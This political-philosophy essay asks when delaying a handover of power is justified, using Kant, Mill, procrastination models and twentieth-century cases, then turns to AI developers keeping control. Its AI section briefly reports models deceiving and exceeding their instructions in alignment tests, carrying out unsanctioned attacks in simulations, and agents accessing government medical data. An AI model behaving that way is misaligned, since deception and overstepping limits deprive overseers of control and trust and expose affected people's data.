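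Macaulay's joke about the swimmer shows that people can't learn to use freedom without having some, but not that they should start with all of it. A beginner who starts in deep water may drown before learning to swim. Macaulay's forecast also assumes that enough order will survive the chaos for hostile theories to correct each other, and Kant thought a hasty reform might destroy that order. The joke is therefore a good answer to a ruler who offers no freedom at all, but a weaker one to a ruler who offers limited freedom to practice with.

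In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill defended the lessons. He thought representative government was the best form for any people able to work it, but that some peoples were not yet able to. He ranked peoples on a scale that began with "savages", a ranking that suited colonial powers well. He argued that a people just coming out of slavery has learned to obey direct commands but not general rules, and stops working when the overseer turns his back. He thought such a people could not govern itself, and that ordinary despotism would only confirm its incapacity. He therefore proposed a "government of leading-strings", named after the cords that held up a child learning to walk. Under this government, the ruler has enough force to compel obedience but seldom uses it, and leaves people to do much for themselves.

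If Mill is right, unreadiness is sometimes a real reason to delay reform, because some institutions depend on habits that people may lack. But he sets strict conditions. He accepts close control only as a way of gradually training people to do without it. A government can also bring a people through one stage in a way that makes them unfit for the next, so a ruler must also be judged by how well he prepares them for later stages. Mill excuses a temporary dictatorship only if the dictator uses all his power to remove the obstacles to freedom. In a country at all advanced, he thinks a good despot does more harm than a bad one, because comfortable subjects lose the energy to govern themselves. He thinks the mild rule of Augustus prepared the Romans to put up with Tiberius.

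Mill says that any education that makes people more than machines eventually makes them claim control over their own actions. On his account, when the small state's lawyers start demanding independence, the demand is a sign that the training has worked, though the king is likely to see disorder and a reason to wait. By Mill's reasoning, the king also can't ask reformers to keep quiet until the people are prepared. In a passage that opens a chapter of the Fraser Institute's *Mill's Considerations on Representative Government* (2023), Mill calls kindling a desire for good institutions "a necessary part of the preparation".

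With these conditions, Mill's tutelage is close to the gradual handover that Kant's note allows. But the tutor decides when the pupil is ready, and Mill saw the problem with this in the British Parliament of his day, which excluded the working classes. He believed its members sincerely wanted to do their duty by the poor and made sacrifices for them, yet hardly ever looked at a question through a working man's eyes. There is no obvious reason to expect a well-meaning tutor to judge any better whether his pupils still need him.

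### Conditions that never come true

Those who delay giving up control can end up keeping it forever, whether their reasons for the delay are sincere or cynical. Four mechanisms can cause this, separately or together, and they require different remedies.

A justified delay can become endless most simply when its condition has no measure. *Microcosmographia Academica* (1908), Francis Cornford's satire on Cambridge university politics, calls this the Principle of Unripe Time. It holds that people should not do now what they think right now, because the moment at which they think it right has not yet arrived. If the king promises to release the small state when it is "mature", nothing can ever show that he is wrong to wait. Cornford adds that time is like the medlar, a fruit that people eat only when it is very soft, and "has a trick of going rotten before it is ripe". A chance for reform can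 pass while everyone waits for a better one, perhaps because the small state's best lawyers grow old or emigrate. The remedy is to make the king say in advance what he would accept as maturity, even if his answer is crude.

Suppose the king answers that he will leave when the small state has thirty trained judges. Anyone can count judges, but the only law school is in his capital and he decides whom it admits. He can keep the condition from being met simply by leaving the school as it is. Mill observed that hardly anyone will qualify for functions "which he has no chance of being allowed to exercise", so young people in the small state may not apply. The king can then truthfully report a shortage of candidates. Conditions that other people can fulfil without his help avoid this problem. If only he can pay for a school, his failure to build it should count against him, not against the small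 state.

A standard can also rise as people approach it. The small state gets its thirty judges, and the king notices that none of them has heard an appeal. After they have heard appeals, he worries about commercial law. He may be sincere each time, since people who look closely at an institution usually find more faults in it. He may also be comparing the small state's courts with his own, which improve every year. The gap then never closes, even if the small state's courts are now better than the king's were when he took over the state. Cornford noticed a related habit in committees, where opponents of a modest measure say that it would block a far more sweeping one, and prefer to name one that nobody can carry out. Writing down the standard at the start and asking whether the holder's own institutions would meet it both give some protection.

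### One more year

The remaining mechanism is repeated postponement, which can make a delay endless even when people act in good faith and the condition for ending it is clear and fixed. In *Procrastination and Obedience* (1991), the economist George Akerlof describes how he meant to post a box of clothes to his friend Joseph Stiglitz. Every morning for more than eight months, he decided to send it the next day. The trouble of going to the post office was vivid each morning, while one more day's delay did little harm. He applies the idea to savings, drug abuse, politics and bureaucracies. Each postponement does little harm, but a long series of them can do a great deal. People also tend to screen out information that counts against their current course, so Akerlof recommends a constant supply of contradictory information.

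*Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) gives a more general model, in which people put extra weight on the present compared with all later times and underestimate how much they will do so again. In a simple version with invented numbers, the king sincerely wants a reform that will bring him 50 units of trouble in the year he carries it out and 5 units of benefit in every year after that. He counts anything later than the current year at nine-tenths of its value. If he acts now, the trouble counts as 50. If he acts next year, the trouble counts as 45 and the lost year of benefit as 4.5, for a total of 49.5. So he postpones for a year, fully expecting to act then because he doesn't foresee having the same bias. The next year he does the same sum and postpones again. After ten years he has lost 50 units of benefit, as much as the trouble he was putting off, and he still hasn't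 carried out the reform.

He could also make a smaller reform, with a burden of 5 and a benefit of 1 a year. If that were his only option, he would act immediately, because the burden is 5 if he acts at once and 5.4 if he waits a year. But if he can choose only one of the two reforms, he plans the larger because it is better in the long run, puts it off every year and carries out neither. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that an attractive new option can have this effect in general, and that people may procrastinate more over important goals than over trivial ones. A holder who keeps finding a better reform to wait for is thus especially likely to put reform off.

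The evidence that self-imposed deadlines prevent endless delay is mixed. *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment* (Bisin and Hyndman, 2019) reports an experiment in which students had to finish tasks that took effort by a fixed date. Many students wanted to set deadlines for themselves, but the deadlines did not raise the share of tasks completed. Students with a bias towards the present procrastinated over a single task, yet controlled themselves when the tasks were repeated. Constitutions are very different from student assignments, but these results give some reason to doubt that a deadline will work when the holder of power both sets and enforces it, and perhaps a reason to divide a handover into regular instalments.

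*Procrastination and Impatience* explains that some economists use "procrastination" only for unplanned postponement that comes from mistaken beliefs, and "delay" for planned postponement by someone who correctly foresees what he will do. Kant's permission covers only planned delay. Someone who has planned a five-year delay can say at the start that he will act in the fifth year, and will still say so in the fourth, whereas a procrastinator says every year that he will act the next year.

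### A model of waiting

A small model shows how long a justified delay should last and how a holder's own interests lengthen it. The model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose that reform might cause public order to collapse, a loss of 100. The risk is 20% if the king reforms now, in year 0, and halves with each year he waits. His subjects lose 3 for each year of waiting. The model has no discounting, so a loss in year 5 counts as much as a loss today. It also assumes that a collapse would hurt the king as much as anyone, so he counts the full 100. The expected loss in the table is the risk multiplied by 100.

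| Year of reform | Risk of collapse | Expected loss from collapse | Subjects' cost of waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 10% | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| 2 | 5% | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| 3 | 2.5% | 2.5 | 9 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 1.25% | 1.25 | 12 | 13.25 |
| 5 | 0.63% | 0.63 | 15 | 15.63 |
| 6 | 0.31% | 0.31 | 18 | 18.31 |
| 7 | 0.16% | 0.16 | 21 | 21.16 |

Another year of waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the expected loss, which is the risk multiplied by 100, by more than the harm of the delay as counted by whoever decides. An impartial judge counts that harm as 3 per year. The first year of waiting lowers the expected loss by 10 and the second by 5. A third would lower it by only 2.5, so the judge reforms in year 2.

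If the king decides when to reform and feels a fifth of what his subjects suffer, each year of waiting harms him by 0.6. He still waits from year 4 to year 5, because that lowers the expected loss by about 0.63. Waiting another year would lower it by only 0.31, so he reforms in year 5. But if he also gains 1 a year from ruling, each year of waiting leaves him 0.4 better off even before he counts the fall in risk. He then never reforms, and every year he can truthfully say that reform will be safer next year.

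A little greed is enough to make the delay endless. With a gain of 0.5 a year, the king reforms in year 7. With a gain of 0.6 he never does, because waiting no longer hurts him and the risk is always falling a little. He waits too long because he shares fully in the danger of reform but only slightly in the harm from delay, a common position for rulers, who have a lot to lose when public order collapses. Caring too little is not the whole problem, because if he felt only a fifth of everything, including the collapse, both sides of his comparison would shrink together and he would reform in year 2, like the impartial judge.

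The table also shows that Kant had reason to fear haste. If the king waits until year 5, his subjects are still better off than if he had reformed at once. They would have done better with the hasty reform only if he waited until year 7 or later.

The king gains less time by exaggerating the danger than by restarting the clock every year. If he persuaded the impartial judge that the risk started at 80%, the judge would wait only until year 4. But suppose he announces every year that the risk is 20% and will halve within a year. The judge would agree to wait each time, because the subjects would lose 3 during the year but their expected loss would fall by 10. By year 7 the subjects have lost 21, and the king still says the risk is 20%. One can find the mistake only by comparing this year's estimate with last year's forecast, which is the kind of contradictory information that Akerlof had in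 mind.

### Dangers that waiting does not reduce

Suppose instead that the risk stays at 20%. The expected harm from reforming in year 0 is then 20, and each year of waiting adds 3, so it is 23 in year 1 and 50 in year 10. The only alternative worth considering is never to reform, which avoids the risk of collapse but harms the subjects by 3 a year for as long as the state lasts. Never reforming is better than reforming now if the state will last only five years, since the harm comes to 15, but reforming now is better if it will last for generations. Waiting ten years and then reforming is not the best choice however long the state will last.

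The same holds for the permanent part of a danger that is otherwise shrinking. If a constant 10% is added to the risk in every year of the table, the impartial judge still reforms in year 2, because each year of waiting lowers the risk by as much as before. So a ruler who wants to postpone reform has to show that it is becoming less dangerous, and fast enough to justify the harm the delay does to other people. A rival who will always be close behind, whether a neighbouring king or a competing AI company, is a permanent danger and so does not justify delay.

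Waiting can help with a constant danger if it brings information. If the king does not know whether his neighbour would invade a newly independent small state, and an envoy may be able to find out by spring, the king has a reason to wait until then. Once the envoy returns, that reason no longer applies, whatever the news, and the king needs a different one to wait another year.

Kant's objection to calling a people unripe for freedom fits the model closely. If people become fit for freedom only by being free, the danger from their inexperience doesn't fall while a ruler keeps them unfree. A constant danger can support reform now or no reform at all, and a ruler who accepts the duty to reform has already ruled out the second option. He therefore has to start now, though he may start where the risk is low, with the district courts, since the danger begins to fall once people have something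 to practise on.

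## Readiness tests and deadlines in political history

The king and his small state are invented, but many twentieth-century governments were in much the same position. They accepted that other people had a claim to self-government or equal treatment, but said the time had not yet come. Some judged readiness for themselves, while others had to meet a deadline set by an outside body. Hardly any of the six cases in the table fits either arrangement exactly.

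| Case | Who decided when | Stated condition | Date promised | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq under Britain | Britain, with League of Nations advice | Ability to "stand alone" | None until 1929, then 1932 | Independent in 1932 |
| South West Africa under South Africa | South Africa | Ability to stand alone | None | Independent in 1990 |
| China under the Kuomintang (Nationalist Party) | The party | Self-governing counties | 1935 | Constitution in 1947, emergency rule until 1991 |
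| Segregated schools in the US South | Local school boards, under federal judges | Removal of practical obstacles | None in 1955 | Token change until the mid-1960s |
| Libya | UN General Assembly | None | 1 January 1952 | Independent on 24 December 1951 |
| Italian Somaliland | UN General Assembly | None | December 1960 | Independent on 1 July 1960 |

### The League's mandates

After the First World War the victors divided Germany's colonies and the Arab provinces of the Ottoman Empire among themselves, agreeing to hold them as "mandates" under the League of Nations rather than annex them. *Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations*, part of the League's founding treaty, made the well-being of peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves" a "sacred trust of civilization" and placed those peoples under the "tutelage" of "advanced nations". The mandates were a form of Mill's government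 of leading-strings, established by treaty without most of his conditions.

The former Ottoman lands got the best terms, since foreign powers were to advise and assist them only "until such time as they are able to stand alone". The peoples of Germany's African and Pacific colonies got no such promise. South Africa could govern neighbouring South West Africa as if it were part of its own territory. Each governing power reported yearly to a commission of experts in Geneva, which could question it but not give it orders. The treaty set no dates and no test for when a people could stand alone.

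The League's experts wrote a test of readiness for independence only after Britain had decided to leave Iraq. Britain found the country expensive to run and announced in 1929 that it would support Iraqi membership of the League in 1932. In 1931 the experts drew up five conditions, including a settled government, enough revenue and courts that treated everyone equally. Several experts doubted that Iraq would protect its minorities. The British high commissioner, Sir Francis Humphrys, replied that Britain would bear the moral responsibility if Iraq proved unworthy of the League's confidence. Iraq became independent on schedule, with British air bases still on its soil, and ten months later Iraqi soldiers massacred Assyrian Christians at Simele. This was the only case in which the League seriously applied a readiness test, and the test did not delay independence, which may well have come too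 early for the Assyrians.

Powers that wanted to keep control of a territory found it easy to delay leaving. France promised Syria independence in a 1936 treaty, but the French parliament never ratified it, and the last French troops left only in 1946. South Africa kept South West Africa, now Namibia, for about seventy years. The UN General Assembly declared the mandate over in 1966, and the International Court of Justice advised in 1971 that South Africa had to withdraw, yet it stayed until 1990. An outside decision that nobody enforces may constrain the power in control little more than a readiness test it judges for itself.

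### Six years of tutelage in China

Sun Yat-sen, who founded the Kuomintang, planned China's path to democracy in three stages: military rule, "political tutelage" under the party, and constitutional government. Unlike the League's treaty, his 1924 programme set out how tutelage would end. Under it, a county would govern itself once officials had taken a census, surveyed the land, organised a police force and built roads, and its people had learned to vote, recall officials and decide laws directly. When more than half of the provinces had reached that stage in all their counties, a national congress would adopt a constitution.

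Anyone could have checked whether most of these conditions had been met. But the party's own officials had to take the census and survey the land, so the party controlled how quickly its rule would end, as the king does when he owns the only law school.

Chiang Kai-shek's government began the tutelage in 1928, three years after Sun's death, and the party set its length at six years the next year. By 1935 very few counties qualified. The government published a draft constitution in 1936 and postponed the assembly that was to adopt it until November 1937. Japan invaded that July. The constitution took effect in December 1947, twelve years late and in the middle of a civil war. Within five months the new National Assembly gave the president emergency powers for as long as the Communist rebellion continued.

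After losing the mainland in 1949, the Kuomintang ruled Taiwan under martial law until 1987. Legislators whom mainland voters had elected in 1947 and 1948 kept their seats for more than forty years, because their constituencies were under Communist control and could not elect successors. In effect, they could not be replaced until the government reconquered the mainland. In 1990 Taiwan's constitutional court set a deadline instead, ordering the remaining members to leave office by 31 December 1991, and they did. Taiwan's voters chose an entirely new legislature in 1992 and elected their president directly in 1996.

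It would be unfair to call all of this bad faith. The Japanese invasion was a strong reason for delay by Kant's standard, though it came after the six years had run out. Defenders of tutelage can also point to Taiwan's local elections, held from 1950, which gave voters and candidates the practice that Kant and Mill both thought necessary. But the people who used that practice to demand more did so against the ruling party's resistance, and they founded an opposition party in 1986 while martial law still forbade it.

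### "All deliberate speed"

In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the US Supreme Court held that racial segregation in public schools violated the Constitution. It left the remedy to a later judgment, *Brown II* (1955), which set no deadline. That judgment required local school boards to work out how to desegregate, under the supervision of federal district judges, and to admit Black children "with all deliberate speed".

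The Court foresaw the risk of stalling. It required a "prompt and reasonable start" and made the boards prove they needed any extra time. A board could cite problems with buildings, buses, staff or district boundaries, but not local hostility to the ruling. These terms were close to the strictest reading of Kant's permission. In practice, though, the boards that had run the segregated schools now decided how fast to desegregate them, and Black families who thought a board was moving too slowly usually had to sue.

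Ten years later, 98% of Black pupils in the South were still in all-Black schools, according to *Southern Schools* by Frankenberg, Siegel-Hawley and colleagues. Leeson (1964) gave a somewhat better figure in *Fewer Than One in Ten Negroes Attending Schools with Whites* because he included the border states, which had desegregated faster. In Alabama, 94 of about 293,000 Black pupils went to school with white children. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights concluded in 1967 that a decade of litigation had produced "only token compliance".

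In 1964 Congress forbade discrimination in any school district that took federal money. Federal officials then told districts to open every grade to Black pupils by the autumn of 1967 if they wanted to keep their grants. In Alabama the number of Black pupils in school with whites rose sixteenfold within a year, to about 1,500, but that was still only one in two hundred of the state's Black pupils.

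*Paying for Progress* (Cascio, Gordon and colleagues, 2010) tested whether the money mattered by comparing districts that stood to lose different amounts per pupil. Districts with more at risk in 1966 were more likely to desegregate, but "just enough to receive their funds". Later court orders did much more to put Black and white pupils in the same schools. A holder of control who must meet a fixed requirement will tend to do exactly what is required, so it matters a good deal how strict the requirement is.

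In 1968 the Supreme Court demanded desegregation plans that would work "now". In 1969 about thirty Mississippi districts won a further postponement from a lower court, with the support of President Nixon's administration. That October the Supreme Court overturned the postponement, ruled out "all deliberate speed" as a standard and ordered every district to end its dual school system "at once". The share of Black children in the South who attended all-Black schools fell from 68% in 1968 to 8% by 1974, according to the Nixon Foundation's *Black History Month President Nixon and School Desegregation* (2016). The foundation credits the president, which overstates his role, since his administration had asked for the delay that the Court refused.

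Some of the change did not last. The share of Black pupils in majority-white Southern schools, a more demanding measure, peaked at 43.5% in 1988 and fell to 23.2% by 2011, slightly below its 1968 level, according to PBS's *The return of school segregation in eight charts*. Population changes explain some of the fall, and court rulings that made it easier for districts to escape their desegregation orders explain some of the rest.

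### One resolution, three colonies

In 1949 Britain and France were still administering the African colonies that Italy had lost in the Second World War. Britain and Italy proposed placing Libya under trusteeship, the UN's successor to the mandate, for ten years, with Britain, Italy and France each taking one region. According to Country Studies, an American government reference series, a UN committee adopted the plan over Libyan protests, but it fell one vote short of the two-thirds majority it needed in the full Assembly. Delegates also voted down an Iraqi proposal for immediate independence.

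The compromise came in November, when the UN General Assembly's *Question of the disposal of the former Italian colonies* recommended that Libya become independent as soon as possible and "in any case not later than 1 January 1952". Such recommendations are not normally binding, but the victorious powers had promised in their peace treaty with Italy to accept whatever the Assembly recommended. They had therefore given up the choice of date before they knew what it would be.

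The Assembly told the administering powers to start transferring power immediately and to report on their progress every year. It appointed the Dutch UN official Adrian Pelt as commissioner, with a council of ten to advise him. Six members came from foreign governments, and the other four represented Libya's three regions and its minorities. A national assembly of Libyans would write the constitution. Nobody had to certify that the country was ready. It would have failed any ordinary test of readiness, since it was extremely poor and roughly nine in ten of its people could not read. Libya became independent on 24 December 1951, a week before the deadline.

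In the same resolution the Assembly put Italian Somaliland back under Italy for ten years, counted from the approval of a trusteeship agreement, so Italy knew from the start when it would have to leave. Seven states voted against returning the colony to its old ruler. The resolution also placed an advisory council of Colombia, Egypt and the Philippines in Mogadishu and required the agreement to provide for institutions leading to full self-government. Italy's administration held local elections in 1954 and national ones in 1956. With the Assembly's consent, the territory became independent on 1 July 1960, five months early, and united with British Somaliland to form Somalia.

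The Assembly gave Eritrea, the remaining colony, no date. It sent a commission from five states to study the inhabitants' wishes and their "capacity" for self-government, along with Ethiopia's claims to the territory. The Assembly then federated Eritrea with Ethiopia, which annexed it in 1962, and the Eritreans became independent only in 1993, after a thirty-year war. Libya and Somaliland had the same former ruler and came under the same resolution, but neither had a neighbour with so strong a claim and such good allies. That difference probably explains both the missing date and what followed, so the three cases are not a controlled experiment.

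### Resolution 1514

Eleven years later the Assembly tried to abolish the readiness test. In Resolution 1514, the Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples, the UN General Assembly (1960) declared that inadequate political, economic, social or educational preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". It called for immediate steps to transfer all powers to the peoples of dependent territories, "without any conditions or reservations". Libya and Somalia were among the 43 African and Asian sponsors.

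The Assembly's position is stricter than Kant's, because it seems to rule out waiting even for missing institutions. The word "pretext" could mean that only insincere appeals to unreadiness are wrong, but that reading is hard to reconcile with the demand for a transfer without conditions.

The colonial powers did not defend permanent rule in the debate, according to the United Nations' *Declaration on Granting Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples*. Britain's delegate accepted that colonialism was out of date but said that each territory was different and that fourteen of Britain's had fewer than 100,000 people. Australia's delegate cited the physical difficulties of New Guinea. The American delegate agreed that colonial responsibility could only be temporary, but wanted governments to "plan soundly for what will replace it". These points were reasonable, but a colonial power could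 have kept making them for a very long time. The declaration passed by 89 votes to none, with nine abstentions, including Australia, Britain and the United States.

The Assembly would not, however, replace the test with a deadline. The Soviet Union proposed that every colony should be independent by the end of 1961. Only 29 states voted for this and 47 voted against, so at least fourteen of the declaration's sponsors did not support it. Some may have wanted to keep the Cold War out of their declaration, and a single deadline for every territory was a crude proposal. A further Soviet amendment, to review progress at the next session, failed to get a two-thirds majority, although in 1961 the Assembly did set up a committee to oversee the declaration. Colonial powers could no longer respectably plead unreadiness, but the Assembly had set no date after which they would be in breach. Portugal,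 which had also abstained, kept its African colonies until its army overthrew the government in 1974.

### Elections after coups

Officers who seize power often promise to hold elections once they have restored order. There have been hundreds of coups, so political scientists can count how many of these promises lead to a vote. Marinov and Goemans (2013), in *Coups and Democracy*, found that most successful coups before 1991 installed lasting rulers, while competitive elections followed most of the later ones. They attribute the change to Western donors, who began to insist on elections after the Cold War.

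*Putsch for Democracy*, a 2008 draft by the two political scientists, followed 202 coups from 1960 onwards and measured the time until a competitive election, meaning one with several parties, a legal opposition and the leader's own office at stake. Such an election came within five years after 20% of coups before 1991 and 68% of those afterwards. *Electoral Reversals* (2011), a later draft, put the second figure at 74%. The exact percentage deserves little weight, because the totals in the earlier draft imply fewer than twenty coups in the later group. The elections were at least real contests, since the sitting leader lost office in about half of those held after 1991.

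To test the role of donors, they compared countries that depended on Western aid to different degrees. Before 1991, aid made no detectable difference. Between 1991 and 2001, each extra tenth of national income that a country received in aid was associated with roughly 39% higher odds of an election in any given year. In their model, a coup leader compares his chances of keeping power without an election with what he would get from an elected government. Donors who threaten to cut off aid reduce his chances of keeping power. This pressure may also discourage officers who want to stay in power from attempting a coup. Some of the rise in elections would then come from a change in who leads coups rather than from coup leaders changing their minds.

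Good Authority's *A coup for democracy* describes how General Salou Djibo, who took power in Niger in 2010, held elections only after securing immunity for himself and his fellow plotters. Someone who holds power may need to know that he will be safe after he gives it up, and setting a deadline does not remove that risk.

A later study disputes the role of donors. In The Conversation's *Military coups in Africa*, the political scientist Sebastian Elischer describes his research with Justin Hoyle on coups between 1989 and 2017. In half of 32 cases, the junta withdrew and stayed out of the next election, a stricter standard than a competitive vote. Elischer and Hoyle examined twelve transitions in five countries closely and found no discernible influence from aid dependence or from membership of organisations with rules against coups. The most important factor was whether the whole army backed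 the coup, and to a lesser extent whether civil society could mobilise against the junta. Twelve transitions are too few to overturn the statistical result, but that result relies on aid as a rough measure of pressure, so the cause of the change after 1991 remains open.

Whatever the cause, the pattern has since broken down in Africa. Powell (2024), in *The Return of Military Regimes*, found that none of the armies that had taken power there since 2021 had handed it to a civilian, not even a friendly figurehead. In Mali, Colonel Assimi Goïta dismissed the civilians in the transitional government in 2021 and made himself president. His government promised elections for February 2022, moved them to 2024, postponed them again for "technical reasons", and in 2025 gave him a renewable five-year term without a vote. Other juntas do hold elections. CSIS's *Cementing Junta Rule* describes how they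 first hold a national dialogue, then a referendum that allows their leaders to stand, and then an election that those leaders are almost certain to win. Chad's Mahamat Déby won his election in 2024 with more than 60% of the vote, and Gabon's Brice Oligui Nguema won his in 2025 with 90%, as Index on Censorship reports.

Goemans and Marinov ended their analysis of aid in 2001 partly because China's growing presence in poor countries might obscure the effect of Western pressure. That caution now looks well judged, since a junta that can find money and weapons elsewhere has much less reason to keep a date that Western donors care about. Elischer's explanation also fits the reversal, because he thinks the armies of Mali, Burkina Faso and Chad largely supported their coups.

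### What happened to Libya and Somalia

Defenders of readiness tests can reply that Libya and Somalia gained little from becoming independent on time. King Idris of Libya banned political parties after the first election in 1952. Muammar Gaddafi overthrew him in September 1969 and ruled for 42 years, and rival governments have divided the country for much of the time since 2014. Somalia began better. Its first president lost a vote in parliament in 1967 and left office peacefully, which was then almost unheard of in Africa. But the army seized power in October 1969, and when its leader, Siad Barre, fell in 1991, the state collapsed. No government controlled the country for the next two decades, which is the loss of public law that Kant feared more than injustice.

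A later date for independence might have helped, but the length of preparation explains little here. Libya had two years' notice and kept its constitutional monarchy for almost eighteen, while Somalia had ten years' notice and kept its elected government for nine. British Somaliland had only a few months to prepare in 1960, yet it has been more orderly than the rest of Somalia since breaking away in 1991. Iraq, which had passed the League's test, had its first military coup four years after independence. It also matters what would have happened during the extra years. In 1949, Libya's alternative was partition among three foreign powers, one of which had recently fought a brutal war to subdue it.

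The Belgian Congo is a better example of haste. Belgian officials had expected independence to be decades away and had trained hardly any Congolese for senior posts. In January 1960, under pressure from nationalists, they agreed to leave by the end of June, and the army mutinied within a week of independence. Five months was far too short because Belgium had done so little to prepare in earlier years. Setting a date several years ahead might have avoided both the lack of preparation and the rushed exit.

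The objection does show the limits of a deadline, which can make a holder of power leave but cannot supply the civil servants, revenue or loyal army that a new government needs. Outsiders also tend to lose interest after independence. These problems are a reason to continue helping after a handover at least as much as they are a reason to delay it.

We cannot measure how well deadlines work in general from six cases in such different places. The biggest problem is that outsiders can usually set a date only when the holder is already weak or half willing to go. Italy had lost a war, and Britain and France had promised in advance to accept the Assembly's decision. South Africa had made no such promise and had an army in the territory. Deadlines may therefore look effective partly because stubborn and powerful holders seldom accept them. The cases do show that a readiness test can outlast everyone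 who wrote it, and that even a very poor country can take over on a fixed date.

The Southern schools are better evidence, because the same school boards faced first an open-ended standard and then firm demands. Much else changed in the South during those years, including who could vote. But those changes affected every district, and Cascio and colleagues still found that districts with more money at stake were more likely to desegregate.

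## Safety and race pressure as reasons for AI developers to keep control

AI stewards, the developers that say they control advanced AI for everyone's benefit, don't hold public office, unlike the governments and school boards that put off reform in the twentieth century. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are probably the clearest examples. The main arguments for letting such companies keep control for now are that sharing it could spread danger and that a company that shares it first may lose to a rival that doesn't.

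### What an AI steward might owe

A steward might owe at least outside oversight, which means letting people it doesn't employ inspect its systems and publish what they find. Sharing decisions would go further by giving outsiders a vote or a veto over, for example, the release of a new model. In a full transfer of control, somebody else would make the decisions and the company would carry them out. A company that says "not yet" should specify which of these it is postponing, because a good reason for refusing a transfer may not justify refusing an inspection.

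It is also unclear who should receive a share. The company's own government is the obvious candidate, because it has courts and elections, but the effects of AI cross borders. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, mentions that OpenAI's agents accessed Australian government medical data and that the company apparently didn't tell officials for weeks. Australians can't vote in American elections. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thinks "decisions that affect us all should be made by us all", and in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* he proposed licences for developers and a duty to prove safety to independent experts. But no existing institution could make such decisions on everyone's behalf.

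Several writers have questioned what gives companies the right to hold this kind of power. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes private AI power as effectively public authority, held without the usual public authorisation. Fair procedures may improve how a company uses its power, but they can't justify its board and chief executive having it. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) raises a similar objection to the written principles that some companies use to train their models, and proposes that the public should write them. *Digital Domination* (2025) starts from the idea that people are unfree whenever someone else can interfere with them unchecked, even if that power is used kindly. On that view, good conduct doesn't reduce a company's obligations.

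The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Automatic Authorities* (2024) that good ends don't justify power unless whoever exercises it has the authority to do so and follows proper procedures. In the earlier *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), he is more sympathetic to companies that govern online life, because if they don't do it responsibly, nobody else will in the near future. That is a fair defence of companies that govern where nobody else does, but it doesn't help a company that works to keep others from governing.

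None of these works applies Kant's permissive laws to AI developers, so comparing a steward with Kant's king is an extrapolation. Neither of Kant's main arguments for patience applies to a steward. Kant left the timing of reform to the ruler because nobody stands above a sovereign to judge it, but legislatures and courts do have authority over a company, and the people it affects can appeal to them. He also tolerated bad constitutions because the alternative might be no law at all, but the courts would still function if OpenAI gave an outside board a veto over its releases.

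Kant's limits on delay carry over better to AI developers. He let the king keep a state that his family had already inherited but forbade him to acquire another. An AI developer that postpones sharing control usually keeps building stronger systems, so every few months it adds to the power it would have to share, and Kant's permission does not cover those additions.

### The safety case

The strongest safety argument for developers keeping control is that some mistakes are permanent. An AI model is a file of numbers, and anyone who copies the file can run the model without the developer's restrictions. If the model can help someone make a biological weapon, nobody can withdraw that help once the file has been copied. Each additional person with access is another way the file could leak, since even an honest inspector may have a weak password. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against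 handing human control over to AI*, cites more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI, who said that employees were asking whether some internal models could safely be released at all.

This is a very good reason not to publish the file, but a much weaker reason to leave every decision about the model to the company. A board can vote on a release without holding a copy, just as legislators oversee nuclear arsenals without knowing how to build a warhead.

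The next argument is that public bodies lack the expertise to decide. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did badly on the company's own alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. It was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to exceed its instructions. The people who built the model found the problem and acted on it, at some commercial cost. A regulator with fewer staff and less access might have missed it.

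Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but finds it "incredibly worrying" that the company was the one to make it, since it has every financial incentive to decide the other way next time. Kant made much the same point about Titus and Marcus Aurelius. The argument from expertise is also weaker than it seems, because governments evidently can hire people who understand these systems. In the same week, the UK's AI Security Institute, a public body, reported that OpenAI's previous model, GPT-6 Astra, which was already released, had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Governments do, however, need the companies' cooperation to test a model before its release.

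### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A steward may also argue that whoever would receive control is unfit to hold it. The king could say this of the neighbouring dynasty that would take over his small state as soon as he left. Anthropic made this kind of argument against the US government in 2026.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, later insisted that AI companies permit "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to permit two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called this surveillance incompatible with democratic values and said that where it was legal, this was only because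 the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. Amodei thought the country might one day need fully autonomous weapons, but that current models were too unreliable to run them.

The Pentagon replied that it didn't want to do either. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the military had no interest in it, according to the German broadcaster DW. Fortune (2026) suggested that the two sides might simply define "autonomous" and "surveillance" differently. But Anthropic complained that the proposed contract language would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards at will, and the talks failed. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which stopped defence contractors from using Claude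 in their Pentagon work.

Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer spoke in court of a "very real prospect of new red lines". The worry is reasonable, because a company that may veto two uses today could veto a third next year, and voters cannot remove its chief executive. Anthropic's lawyer answered that a government that distrusts a product can stop buying it. In April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Pentagon's supply chain risk label, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military supplies during a conflict, according to the order quoted in the trade publication MeriTalk. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one legal basis for the label unlawful. On 25 September the Washington court upheld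 another by two votes to one, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

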